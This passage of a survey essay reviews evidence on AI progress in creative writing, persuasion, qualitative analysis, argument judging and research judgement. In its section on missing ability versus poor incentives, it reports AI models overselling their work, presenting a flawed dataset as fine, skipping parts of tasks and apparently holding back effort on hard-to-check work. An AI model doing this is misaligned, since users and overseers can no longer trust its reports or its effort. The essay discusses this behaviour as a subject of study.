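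Judges, whether people or models, also shouldn't know who wrote a text. Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025) describes an experiment by Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals, who asked 556 people and a panel of language models which of two texts better captured a particular style. Both groups' answers changed depending on who they were told had written each text. So first impressions of a newly launched model are weak evidence, because the people giving them know which model wrote the text.

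### How far model judges agree with readers

Expert readers are slow and expensive, so many writing benchmarks use model judges. To test such judges, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,480 pairs of stories posted on Reddit in answer to the same prompts. The researchers treated the story with more upvotes as the better one. They kept only pairs in which the winner led by a clear margin and had been posted later, which gave it less time to collect votes. Longer stories still won 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

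The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Small open models agreed about 56–60% of the time. Reward models trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%. When Fein and colleagues trained a judge to reason in writing before giving its verdict, its accuracy was only 72%. Long reasoning has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics, but it did not help here.

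A judge that agrees with people 73% of the time on these stories may do much worse at comparing language models. People wrote all the stories in the test, and the gaps in votes were large. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the stories, and a trained reward model picked the best and worst for each of 40 prompts. Forty-six crowd-workers preferred the story it picked as best 57% of the time and the one it picked as worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. This may be partly because stories from two similar models differ less than stories from thousands of Reddit users.

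*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) had people and a model judge rate 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models on 11 qualities, with 5 as the top mark. For creativity, people gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the models' stories 3.27, a difference well within chance. The model judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and the models' stories 5.00. It gave every machine-written story full marks on six of the qualities, including originality, so it could not have ranked one model above another on those qualities.

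On the human stories, the judge's marks did vary, but they correlated weakly at best with readers' marks, with rank correlations of 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's marks for creativity correlated most closely with its marks for elaboration, while people's correlated with novelty, originality and surprise, among other things. Tutone and colleagues used one judge and asked it for absolute marks. A judge that compares stories in pairs might agree with readers more.

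Model judges seem more dependable on structure. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compares stories written from a complete brief with stories written from a brief that arrived in pieces. Stories from the complete brief scored 0.48 points higher on structure in automated grading and 0.53 points higher with human readers. On originality, the automated scores were slightly higher for the piecemeal stories, while human readers tended to prefer the others, though with only 50 pairs the human result could be chance. The automated craft scores were 0.25 points higher for the complete brief, but this gap vanished among pairs that followed their instructions equally well, so the craft scores may partly reflect how well the stories followed instructions.

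Three biases recur in this work:

- **Length.** When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model without first balancing the lengths of the stories, it strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.
- **Ornament.** Surge AI compared expert writers' choices with those of EQ-Bench, a creative writing leaderboard graded by a Claude model, and found agreement as low as 43%, worse than tossing a coin. In one example, the grader preferred a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences. Its author, Kimi K2 Instruct, then ranked second on EQ-Bench but came 33rd of 35 on Surge AI's own leaderboard.
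- **Machine prose.** Researchers often worry that a judge will favour models from its own family, and Motwani and colleagues used three different judges on one benchmark to guard against such biases. The judge in Tutone's study gave full marks to stories from several models, which suggests a broader preference for machine-written text. Using a panel of judges would not remove a preference that they all share.

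Surge AI sells expert human judgement, so it has an interest in showing that automated judgement fails. But its EQ-Bench example fits the independent results and shows how a developer's models could rise on a writing leaderboard while their prose got worse.

### What happens when the scores run out of room

Scores on a writing benchmark can approach the maximum while the quality of the prose remains in doubt. In Lech Mazur's test, each model wrote 500 stories of about 400–500 words, and each story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a motivation. Seven model graders answered 16 questions about every story, and the benchmark reported the average mark out of 10. The untrained model in Motwani's experiment, which had only 4 billion parameters, scored the equivalent of 7.7, leaving 2.3 points on the scale to distinguish its stories from any better ones.

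Mazur has since replaced the marks out of 10 with ratings, which a statistical model calculates from model judges' comparisons of pairs of stories. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* labels the old version "flawed" and stopped updating its data in August 2025. It reports that the new ratings are centred on zero and depend on which models are in the pool. A model's rating can therefore change even if its stories stay the same.

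Paired comparisons can keep ranking models indefinitely because they have no maximum score. But they also have no fixed standard of quality, so they can't show how much models' prose has improved since 2024. Epoch AI's general index requires scores on a fixed scale, so it can't include these comparisons. The general factor described earlier is therefore based on data that includes little current evidence about prose.

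### Blind comparisons with human writers

The most careful human study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), used models from 2024. It compared 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. They all received the same 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

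The same 28 experts, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. The study reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. They divide the odds of choosing the machine passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the machine passage with probability *p*, then

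odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The experts' odds ratio of 0.13 for the quality of prompted passages therefore means that they chose the machine passage about 27% of the time. The table gives all the results in this form.

| Readers | Prompted models: quality | Prompted models: style | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: quality | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

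Chakrabarty and Dhillon, reporting on the same experts, give larger margins. Human passages won 82.7% of comparisons against passages from prompted models, but after fine-tuning, the machine passages won 62%. Each comparison was decided by a majority of three judges, which makes a modest preference look larger. If each judge independently chose the human passage 73% of the time, the majority would choose it 82% of the time.

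Expert readers clearly preferred the human passages to GPT-4o's before it was fine-tuned, and slightly preferred GPT-4o's afterwards. The fine-tuning had a median cost of $81 per author and taught the model no mathematics or programming. So at least one 2024 model could produce much better prose than those models ordinarily did. This weakens the idea that better prose required greater general ability. It also weakens the hope that prose will improve automatically as models get better at mathematics, since the improvement here came from training on good books.

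The result covers only a narrow part of writing. The passages were short and imitated an established voice, and the brief supplied most of the content. A novelist also has to decide what happens and sustain the story for hundreds of pages. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026.

General readers agreed with each other little more than chance would predict when judging the quality of prompted passages, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Experts scored 0.41. A reward model trained on general readers' choices would therefore have few consistent preferences to learn from. Training on experts' choices would give a clearer signal, but it might produce prose that most readers like less.

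A less controlled test compared a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with stronger writers. In a New York Times quiz, readers chose between the model's passages and passages by authors including Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin and Hilary Mantel. According to SmarterX, more than 86,000 people took the quiz, and 54% of them preferred the model's passages. With so many readers, chance differences in who took part can't explain the majority, but the choice of passages could. Each passage was a few sentences taken out of context, and the writer Ben Mauk objected that judging single paragraphs is not how literature works.

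Comparing this 54% with the 57% that general readers gave the prompted models of 2024 does not show that prose stood still, because the human opponents, the readers and the length of the passages all differed.

### Successive models under one method

No known study has had expert readers compare models from 2024 to late 2026 using a single method, so general claims about progress have little evidence behind them. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling assistant developed with writers, states that models' apparent creative skills are improving as new models appear, but its example is the fine-tuning experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Motwani and colleagues, citing other research, state that the gap between open-ended and checkable work has widened. Both claims could be right if prose is improving more slowly than mathematics.

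Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* comes closest to a consistent series of judgements across model generations. Professional writers, including screenwriters, poets and speechwriters, compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. The requests range from bedtime stories and emails to landlords to poems in the style of the 1950s Beat poets. The first ranking drew on more than 5,000 comparisons. By August 2026 the leaderboard covered 35 models, though none from 2024.

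The last column below converts ratings into win rates, assuming the usual Elo scale, on which a model that leads by *d* points wins a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons.

| Series | Ratings, oldest to newest | Expected win rate of newest over oldest |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | K2 885, K2.5 993, K2.6 1026, K3 1066 | 74% |
| GPT | 5.2 955, 5.4 980, 5.5 1038, 5.6 Sol 1061 | 65% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 1015, 4.6 1046, 4.7 1038, 4.8 1038, 5 1055 | 56% |
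| Gemini Flash | 3 1053, 3.5 1066, 3.6 1075 | 53% |

Every series ends higher than it began, which is fair evidence that prose kept improving. The series that started lowest gained the most. Those that started near the top improved little, and the four Claude Opus models from 4.6 to 5 are hard to tell apart because each rating has a margin of about 20 points either way. That could mean that prose is levelling off, or that writers' preferences between two competent answers are mostly personal. Claude Fable 5, rated 1118, is evidence against a firm ceiling because it would beat Opus 4.5 in about 64% of comparisons.

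The ratings also don't simply follow general ability. Google's lighter Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked above both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the leaderboard combines fiction with business and everyday writing, so a high rating may reflect good emails more than good stories. It also compares models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how close any of them has come to a skilled human writer.

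### When the scores rose and the prose got worse

The clearest exception to steady progress is GPT-5.2. When it launched in December 2025, OpenAI claimed that it beat all existing models by a substantial margin on a wide range of tasks, with particularly strong results in professional work, coding and mathematical reasoning (Fortune, 2025). But users complained that its prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

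OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5 for natural conversation and help with writing. The model lacked the long reasoning that had raised the scores of OpenAI's o-series models in competition mathematics. It was an early example of a model whose prose people valued more than its benchmark rank would suggest.

In January 2026, a developer asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the complaints over GPT-5.2's writing. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," and said that OpenAI had limited capacity and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* and Futurism's *Regression to Mean* both report his remarks.

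GPT-5.2 also wrote poorly for a leading model in Surge AI's results, where the version offered to developers ranked 30th of 35. Judges thought it excellent at emails and marketing copy but weak at creative tasks. The chat version scored 991 points, compared with 955 for the developer version, which suggests that how OpenAI tuned the model for use affected its writing.

GPT-5.2 reasoned better than GPT-4.5 but wrote worse, so any benefit of better reasoning to its prose was evidently too small to make up for the neglect of writing. Altman's explanation fits the earlier example of a developer that shifts its effort towards the benchmark. Such a shift should be reversible, and the later ratings of 1038 and 1061 suggest that OpenAI largely reversed it within months. In release notes quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, OpenAI describes an updated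 GPT-5.5 Instant as "easier to read" and "more natural in everyday conversations".

Altman also hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5. That is hard to check, because GPT-4.5 is not on Surge AI's leaderboard, and OpenAI scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for June 27, 2026. The evidence for the regression consists of complaints and an executive's admission, and there is no published blind comparison of the two models.

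### Good stories that are too much alike

Comparing texts in pairs can't reveal a fault that appears only across hundreds of them. A model might write a good story about a lonely widow and then write much the same story for everyone who asks. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent studies that report increasing sameness in AI writing, including *StoryScope* (2026), on the recurring features of AI fiction.

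Their own results show that machine prose is still recognisable. They gave leading models a single text with no other help and asked who wrote it. Across 24 collections of documents, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully machine-written texts and misclassified only one of 9,687 human texts as machine-written. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company's models must therefore share patterns that recur across texts and differ from those of other companies' models.

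The sameness extends beyond favourite phrases. One collection contained stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of these cases, presumably based on the stories' events and structure. Other models did so much less often, with Opus 5.5 at 64% and Gemini 4 Argon at 30%.

Models have become much better at recognising machine prose. On a smaller sample, accuracy at telling human from machine prose and at telling whose ideas a text contained rose from roughly 55% for GPT-4o to 75–80% for GPT-5.2 and at least 94% for Fable 5.2. Recognition is a verifiable task, since the researchers know who wrote each text, and across 61 models the combined accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with Epoch AI's index of general ability. But models can evidently learn to recognise a style and still write in it.

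Prose that is recognisable as AI-written isn't necessarily bad. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts liked prompted passages less the more confidently a detector identified them as AI, but general readers did not. Fine-tuning on an author's books cut the share of passages the detector flagged from 97% to 3%, so training can move a model away from the usual style.

Predictable wording may contribute to the sameness. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measures perplexity, which is how unexpected a text's words are to a language model. In both collections of stories, human writing had higher perplexity than the output of every model tested, even when a separate model did the scoring. But raising perplexity would be a poor goal for training, because Tutone and colleagues found that people rated less predictable stories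 slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.23 for effectiveness.

Training for quality can also reduce variety without affecting the score. In Motwani's experiment, models trained with two different methods scored almost the same on Mazur's test. But the model trained on a fixed rubric kept 73% of the original model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, compared with 93% for the model trained on changing criteria.

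### Writing that changes minds

Persuasion can be measured without relying on anyone's taste. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people exchanged messages with either a language model or a human persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research on them.

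The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

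The models' advantage came mainly from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

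Even under these limits, the models equalled some of the best debaters in the world, so they must have chosen and worded their arguments well. But the experiments measure how quickly a writer can give one reader relevant claims and answer that reader's objections. They don't test voice, originality or the structure of a long piece. Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model tested, but the experiments don't establish a trend across generations.

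Most of the persuasive effect also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effects on giving had disappeared after about four and a half months.

Many benchmarks already test something close to broad knowledge and fast recall, so it is unsurprising that models with high scores persuade well. Knowing what to leave out matters a great deal in an essay or a story, but it would probably have been a disadvantage in these conversations.

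## Qualitative analysis and research judgement

Knowing what to leave out matters even more when the work produces an interpretation or a decision. A sociologist who reads thirty interviews must decide which remarks belong together, and the head of a laboratory must decide which of ten experiments to run. There is less evidence about such work than about prose. The evidence suggests that models have become much better at judging other people's arguments, but it is mixed on whether they are getting better at choosing what to investigate.

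### Reading interviews for themes

In thematic analysis, a researcher reads transcripts, attaches short labels called codes to passages, and groups the codes into themes. Two careful researchers can find different themes in the same interviews, so a model that disagrees with human coders isn't necessarily wrong.

In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), four evaluators compared human and machine codes for 24 interview segments without knowing which were which. In the first 17 segments, the model's codes won 42 of 68 votes, or 62%. A majority preferred the model's codes in eight segments and the human codes in four, and the evaluators split evenly on the other five. If the evaluators had voted independently, there would have been about as many even splits. The model's codes seem to have been at least as acceptable as the human ones, but the evaluators had little shared idea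 of what makes a code better, so their votes would be a weak reward signal for training a model.

Machine and human analyses also differ in structure. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) reports that a model used fewer distinct codes than human annotators and grouped them into fewer, much larger themes. A broad theme such as "trust" can hide the few remarks that contradict the rest.

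Some of this may come from how researchers run the models. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the transcripts of 31 participants in four batches, because too much text at once can degrade its output. The researchers then pooled the codes and merged similar ones, which could remove real distinctions along with duplicates. The wording of the prompt also matters. When *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) asked models for the "codes" in interviews with survivors of firearm violence, the models often discussed slang, and asking for "themes" worked better.

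None of these comparisons tested successive generations of a model on the same interviews, so they can't show whether qualitative analysis improved along with benchmark scores. Researchers could test this with little extra work by giving old and new models the segments from the blind comparison, which humans have already coded.

### Judging an argument

Philosophers rarely settle whether a theory is true, but they can often agree whether a particular criticism of it succeeds. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, built a benchmark on this observation. They collected texts defending positions in fields such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, with criticisms of each text. They rated each criticism from 0 to 1 on qualities including how central the disputed point is, how well the attack works and how good the criticism is overall.

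One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated this criticism between 0 and 0.05, because the premise is only about what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better criticism, which the experts rated 0.95 or more, is that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, since anyone who calls all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true is also endorsing her moral beliefs.

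Cooper and colleagues score a model by comparing its ranking of criticisms of a text with the main expert's ranking. Each pair that the model orders differently from the expert adds to its error in proportion to the gap between the expert's two ratings.

| Model | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.173 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| o1 | 0.122 |
| o3 | 0.094 |
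| GPT-5 | 0.080 |

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) also asks people to evaluate arguments, but it has an answer key. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored 149, ahead of about 40% of human test-takers, and GPT-4 scored 163, ahead of about 88%. A later model reached the maximum of 180. Performance on the expert-rated arguments did not improve in step with LSAT scores. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on those arguments was too small to distinguish from chance, but GPT-5 later cut GPT-4o's error nearly in half.

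Cooper and colleagues also looked at whether long reasoning helps. In ten comparisons between a model that reasoned at length and the same or a similar model that did not, reasoning reduced the error six times, increased it three times and made no difference once. Most of the differences were small. Their best guess was that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. If they are right, the result is direct evidence of weak transfer, but the pattern may no longer hold for the leading models. In a small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, reasoning cut the error of the newer Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.065 to 0.050.

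In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined an enlarged version of the dataset, containing 1,461 criticisms, with two other tests. One checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example that it never rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. The expert-rated arguments make up 60% of the index and the other two tests 20% each.

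According to Epoch AI, the argument score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts disagree somewhat with each other, even an ideal model would score only about 85. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off.

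This is some of the best evidence that an ability without an answer key has kept improving. But models have come closest to a perfect score on the part that does have an answer key. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, while the leading scores on expert-rated arguments remained well below the maximum. Fable 5 was also Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks, but it did not get the highest score on the index.

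Part of the rise could come from models marking down criticisms because they are machine-written. Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that this could earn a good score, because the model-written criticisms in the dataset were disproportionately weak. Leading models have become very good at recognising machine-written prose over the same period.

The index also tests only whether models can judge arguments, which may be easier than developing them. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models try to define a concept, look for counterexamples and repair the definition. Human philosophers can make progress this way over many years, but the models' definitions became longer and less natural with repeated rounds and kept returning to the same ideas.

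### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's early test of research judgement used real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on problems such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher sent the work off course for a while. It showed various Claude models only what had happened before each of these moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

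Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. The figure was 55% for Opus 4.6, 59% for Opus 4.7, and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

A score of 51% falls short of parity with the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had gone wrong. Suppose that every step is either good or bad and that the judge picks at random between two steps of equal quality. At moments when the researcher chose badly, a model that always chooses badly would still win 50% of the time. If the researchers and a model each choose well 70% of the time, independently of one another, the model would win 70% of these comparisons outright and half of the remaining 30%, for a total of 85%. That isn't a realistic target, because real steps differ by degree and these moments may have been unusually hard for anyone, but a model with the same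 judgement as the researchers should still score well above 50%.

Anthropic says that this was not a like-for-like comparison, and a footnote gives the other side. On 127 moments when the researcher had already chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If detours make up a share *d* of all decisions, and the two sets of moments are typical of bad and good decisions, the best model's overall win rate is

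0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

If researchers went wrong in one decision in five, the model would win about 29% of the time. It would reach 50% only if they went wrong in 68% of decisions. On these figures, researchers who usually choose sensibly still have better judgement than the models.

Anthropic included the control set to check for bias in the judge. It shows that the judge didn't simply prefer suggestions from models, but it doesn't rule out hindsight bias. A judge given the outcome may mark down a reasonable step that led nowhere and give too much credit to one that happened to work. This would raise the models' results at the detours and lower them in the control set. The judge would also have to guess where the models' suggestions would have led, since the sessions had followed the researchers' choices.

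The improvement over time is better evidence than any one model's score. Every model faced the same moments and the same human choices, so the selection of bad decisions can't explain the 13-point rise. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain. Newer Claude models might also phrase their suggestions in ways that a Claude judge scores more highly. Researchers could check this by judging the suggestions without knowing their source. Anthropic gave no trend for the control set, so the results don't show whether models are also getting better at matching good decisions.

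### Choosing what to investigate

Models can already choose experiments well when they can measure their progress with a score. In another Anthropic project, Claude agents looked for ways in which a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the performance the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

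*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments when they have no score to pursue. Six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold, and ranked them by how worthwhile they were to run. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, so the test did not depend on guesses about their results.

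Three models audited the results, and two of them had checked beforehand whether the ideas were new. They judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that model reviewers thought was not obvious. The models that proposed the experiments were much less impressive at choosing among them. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the model had written down first.

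General ability did make a difference. About three in five experiments proposed by the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. One of the smaller models, GPT-6 Luna, proposed sound experiments as often as the larger GPT-6.1 Sol, but its sound experiments gave informative evidence about half as often (38% against 74%). Checking only whether the experiments were sound would have missed this difference. However, Kanke did not compare the models with human researchers, and the models used as auditors may favour the same kinds of experiments as the models that proposed them.

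In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, asked for research proposals, and compared more than 90,000 of them with papers that people published in 2026. A language model summarised each proposal or paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The score for ideas is the share of these items in the human papers that similar proposals matched, with more weight for headings under which matches are rarer. The weight of a heading is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the proportion of human papers that match another human paper under that heading. A heading therefore has a weight of 1 if half of the papers match another, and 4 if a sixteenth do.

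On average, the models reached only 18% of the level at which human papers matched one another. They did better at finding the problems that people would work on than at finding the approaches people would take. The results for three of the models, when each could see earlier proposals by other copies of itself, also run against the usual trend:

| Source of ideas | Machine learning systems | Code generation | World models | Automated research |
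|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | 6.0% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) | 2.3% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Human papers | 13.6% | 11.3% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

In all four areas, the oldest model matched the largest number of human ideas, but the literature the models cited became steadily more like what people cited, from Llama to Claude to Gemini. Research judgement apparently improved in choosing literature but not in generating ideas.

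These are mostly light, inexpensive models, so leading models might do better. Matching what other researchers do is also a questionable measure of taste, since a brilliant proposal might match nothing. Zhong and colleagues checked this by asking experts to review proposals and papers without knowing their source. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests most were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. The comparison still favours humans, because people writing in 2026 could read one another's latest work, while the models' literature stopped in 2025.

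### Missing ability or poor incentives

Models may perform poorly on hard-to-measure work because they lack the ability or because training gives them little incentive to use it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, leaned towards the second explanation in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026. Greenblatt had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long and difficult projects. On conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, the models seemed to "barely try at all". More generally, models seemed to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well.

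Greenblatt blamed overselling mainly on training that rewards work for looking finished when graders can't easily tell whether it is. The apparent lack of effort probably has partly separate causes, but Greenblatt thought the two problems were related. The best evidence for unused ability comes from the models' answers to Greenblatt's direct questions. A model that had presented a badly flawed dataset as if it were fine would immediately identify the flaw when asked whether there were any problems. A model that had skipped part of a task would report the omission when asked whether it had followed all the instructions.

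These are one user's impressions, and Greenblatt admits that it is often unclear whether a failure comes from poor motivation or limited ability. Most of the examples involve flaws that are easy to recognise once someone looks for them, so they don't show that a model could write a good philosophical essay if it tried harder. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar pattern at AI companies, where agents were strong when progress was easy to verify and much weaker when a task needed strategic judgement. Either poor motivation or limited ability could explain that pattern.

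*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides more controlled evidence for unused ability. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on expert ratings from the argument dataset, which closed about half the accuracy gap with Claude Opus 4.8. In a longer run, training on only 262 rated criticisms cut its error on new ones from 0.111 to 0.053. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model philosophy from scratch, and the researchers concluded that models are "pretty under-elicited" on conceptual reasoning.

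But most of the gain came from rejecting bad criticisms. Before training, the model gave scores of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the very weak criticisms written by models and 10% of equally weak ones written by people. After training, it scored none of them that high. It may mainly have learned to score fluent prose lower, though the gains remained when the researchers had the criticisms reworded. They had not yet tested whether using the judge as a reward would make a model produce better arguments, and they expected models to find ways to exploit it.

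Developers can also reward models for the parts of research judgement that have measurable outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes 11,488 pairs of research ideas, drawn from 724 leaderboards, for training models to predict which idea in each pair will perform better. This training rewards a model for choosing between two ideas on a shared measure of success, but not for deciding whether that measure is worth improving.

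Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing a model's incentives while keeping its knowledge the same. They could adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used to study reward-seeking to train one copy of the model to believe that experts will examine its essays closely and another to believe that graders will only skim them. Both copies would then write essays on the same questions, and experts would judge the essays without knowing which copy wrote them. If the first copy's essays were much better, the model must have had ability that it wasn't using. If both copies' essays were equally poor, lack of effort would be a less likely explanation, provided that the training had changed the copies' beliefs.

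The experts could also read a hundred attempts by the same model at each essay. A few excellent attempts would suggest that the model has the ability but seldom uses it, while a hundred poor ones would suggest that it lacks the ability. Researchers could also train the model further on a few hundred expert-rated essays. If it improved quickly, including at other kinds of conceptual work, that would suggest the training had brought out an ability it already had. If it improved slowly and only on the trained topics, it would more likely be learning a new ability.

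### Progress that a pass-or-fail score hides

The experiment in which 12 models tried to reproduce the same research suggests another reason why models may seem not to improve at difficult work. The research was about debate as a way of supervising AI. A small neural network, the judge, has to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two debaters take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. To reproduce the research correctly, a model has to train the judge and build the debate, in which each debater searches ahead for its best move.

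The experimenter gave each model three attempts and counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed on a pass-or-fail measure, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but not the rest, and o1 was the first to build a genuine search and debate, in one of its three attempts. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts succeeded.

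A researcher who asks each new model for an experiment and rejects every answer could therefore miss years of progress. But meeting more requirements doesn't always make work more useful, because a program could meet most of them and still give a worthless result. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater cooperate with its opponent.

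The list of requirements was also possible only because the research already existed. Expert ratings can serve a similar purpose for judging arguments, and they also show gradual improvement. Cooper and colleagues could use them because their experts resolved most large disagreements through discussion. The evaluators of interview codes disagreed so often that a finer scale might mostly have recorded their personal preferences.

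Nobody can list all the requirements for new research in advance, because part of the work is finding out what a good result would require. The five headings that Zhong and colleagues used give partial credit, but by that measure the newer models were no better at matching human ideas. Finer scoring can reveal progress that coarser scoring misses, but that is no reason to assume that every repeated failure hides some progress.

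## Mathematics: from final answers to proofs to understanding

Models' ability to prove theorems became much easier to measure within two years. In early 2025, programs could check a model's final answer to a contest problem, but experts had to read its proofs line by line. By November 2026, models had helped to prove famous conjectures in a form that a computer could check from start to finish. Mathematicians still can't measure whether a model asks good questions or whether people can learn from its explanations.

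| Work | Usual check | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A program compares it with a key | The answer is right, perhaps for the wrong reasons |
| Written proof | Experts mark it, often against a scheme | The argument holds, as far as the markers can tell |
| Solution to an open problem | Referees read it for months, or a proof checker runs through it | The claim is true, though someone must still search the literature to see if it is new |
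| Good question, concept or explanation | Other mathematicians take it up or ignore it, over years | There is no agreed standard |

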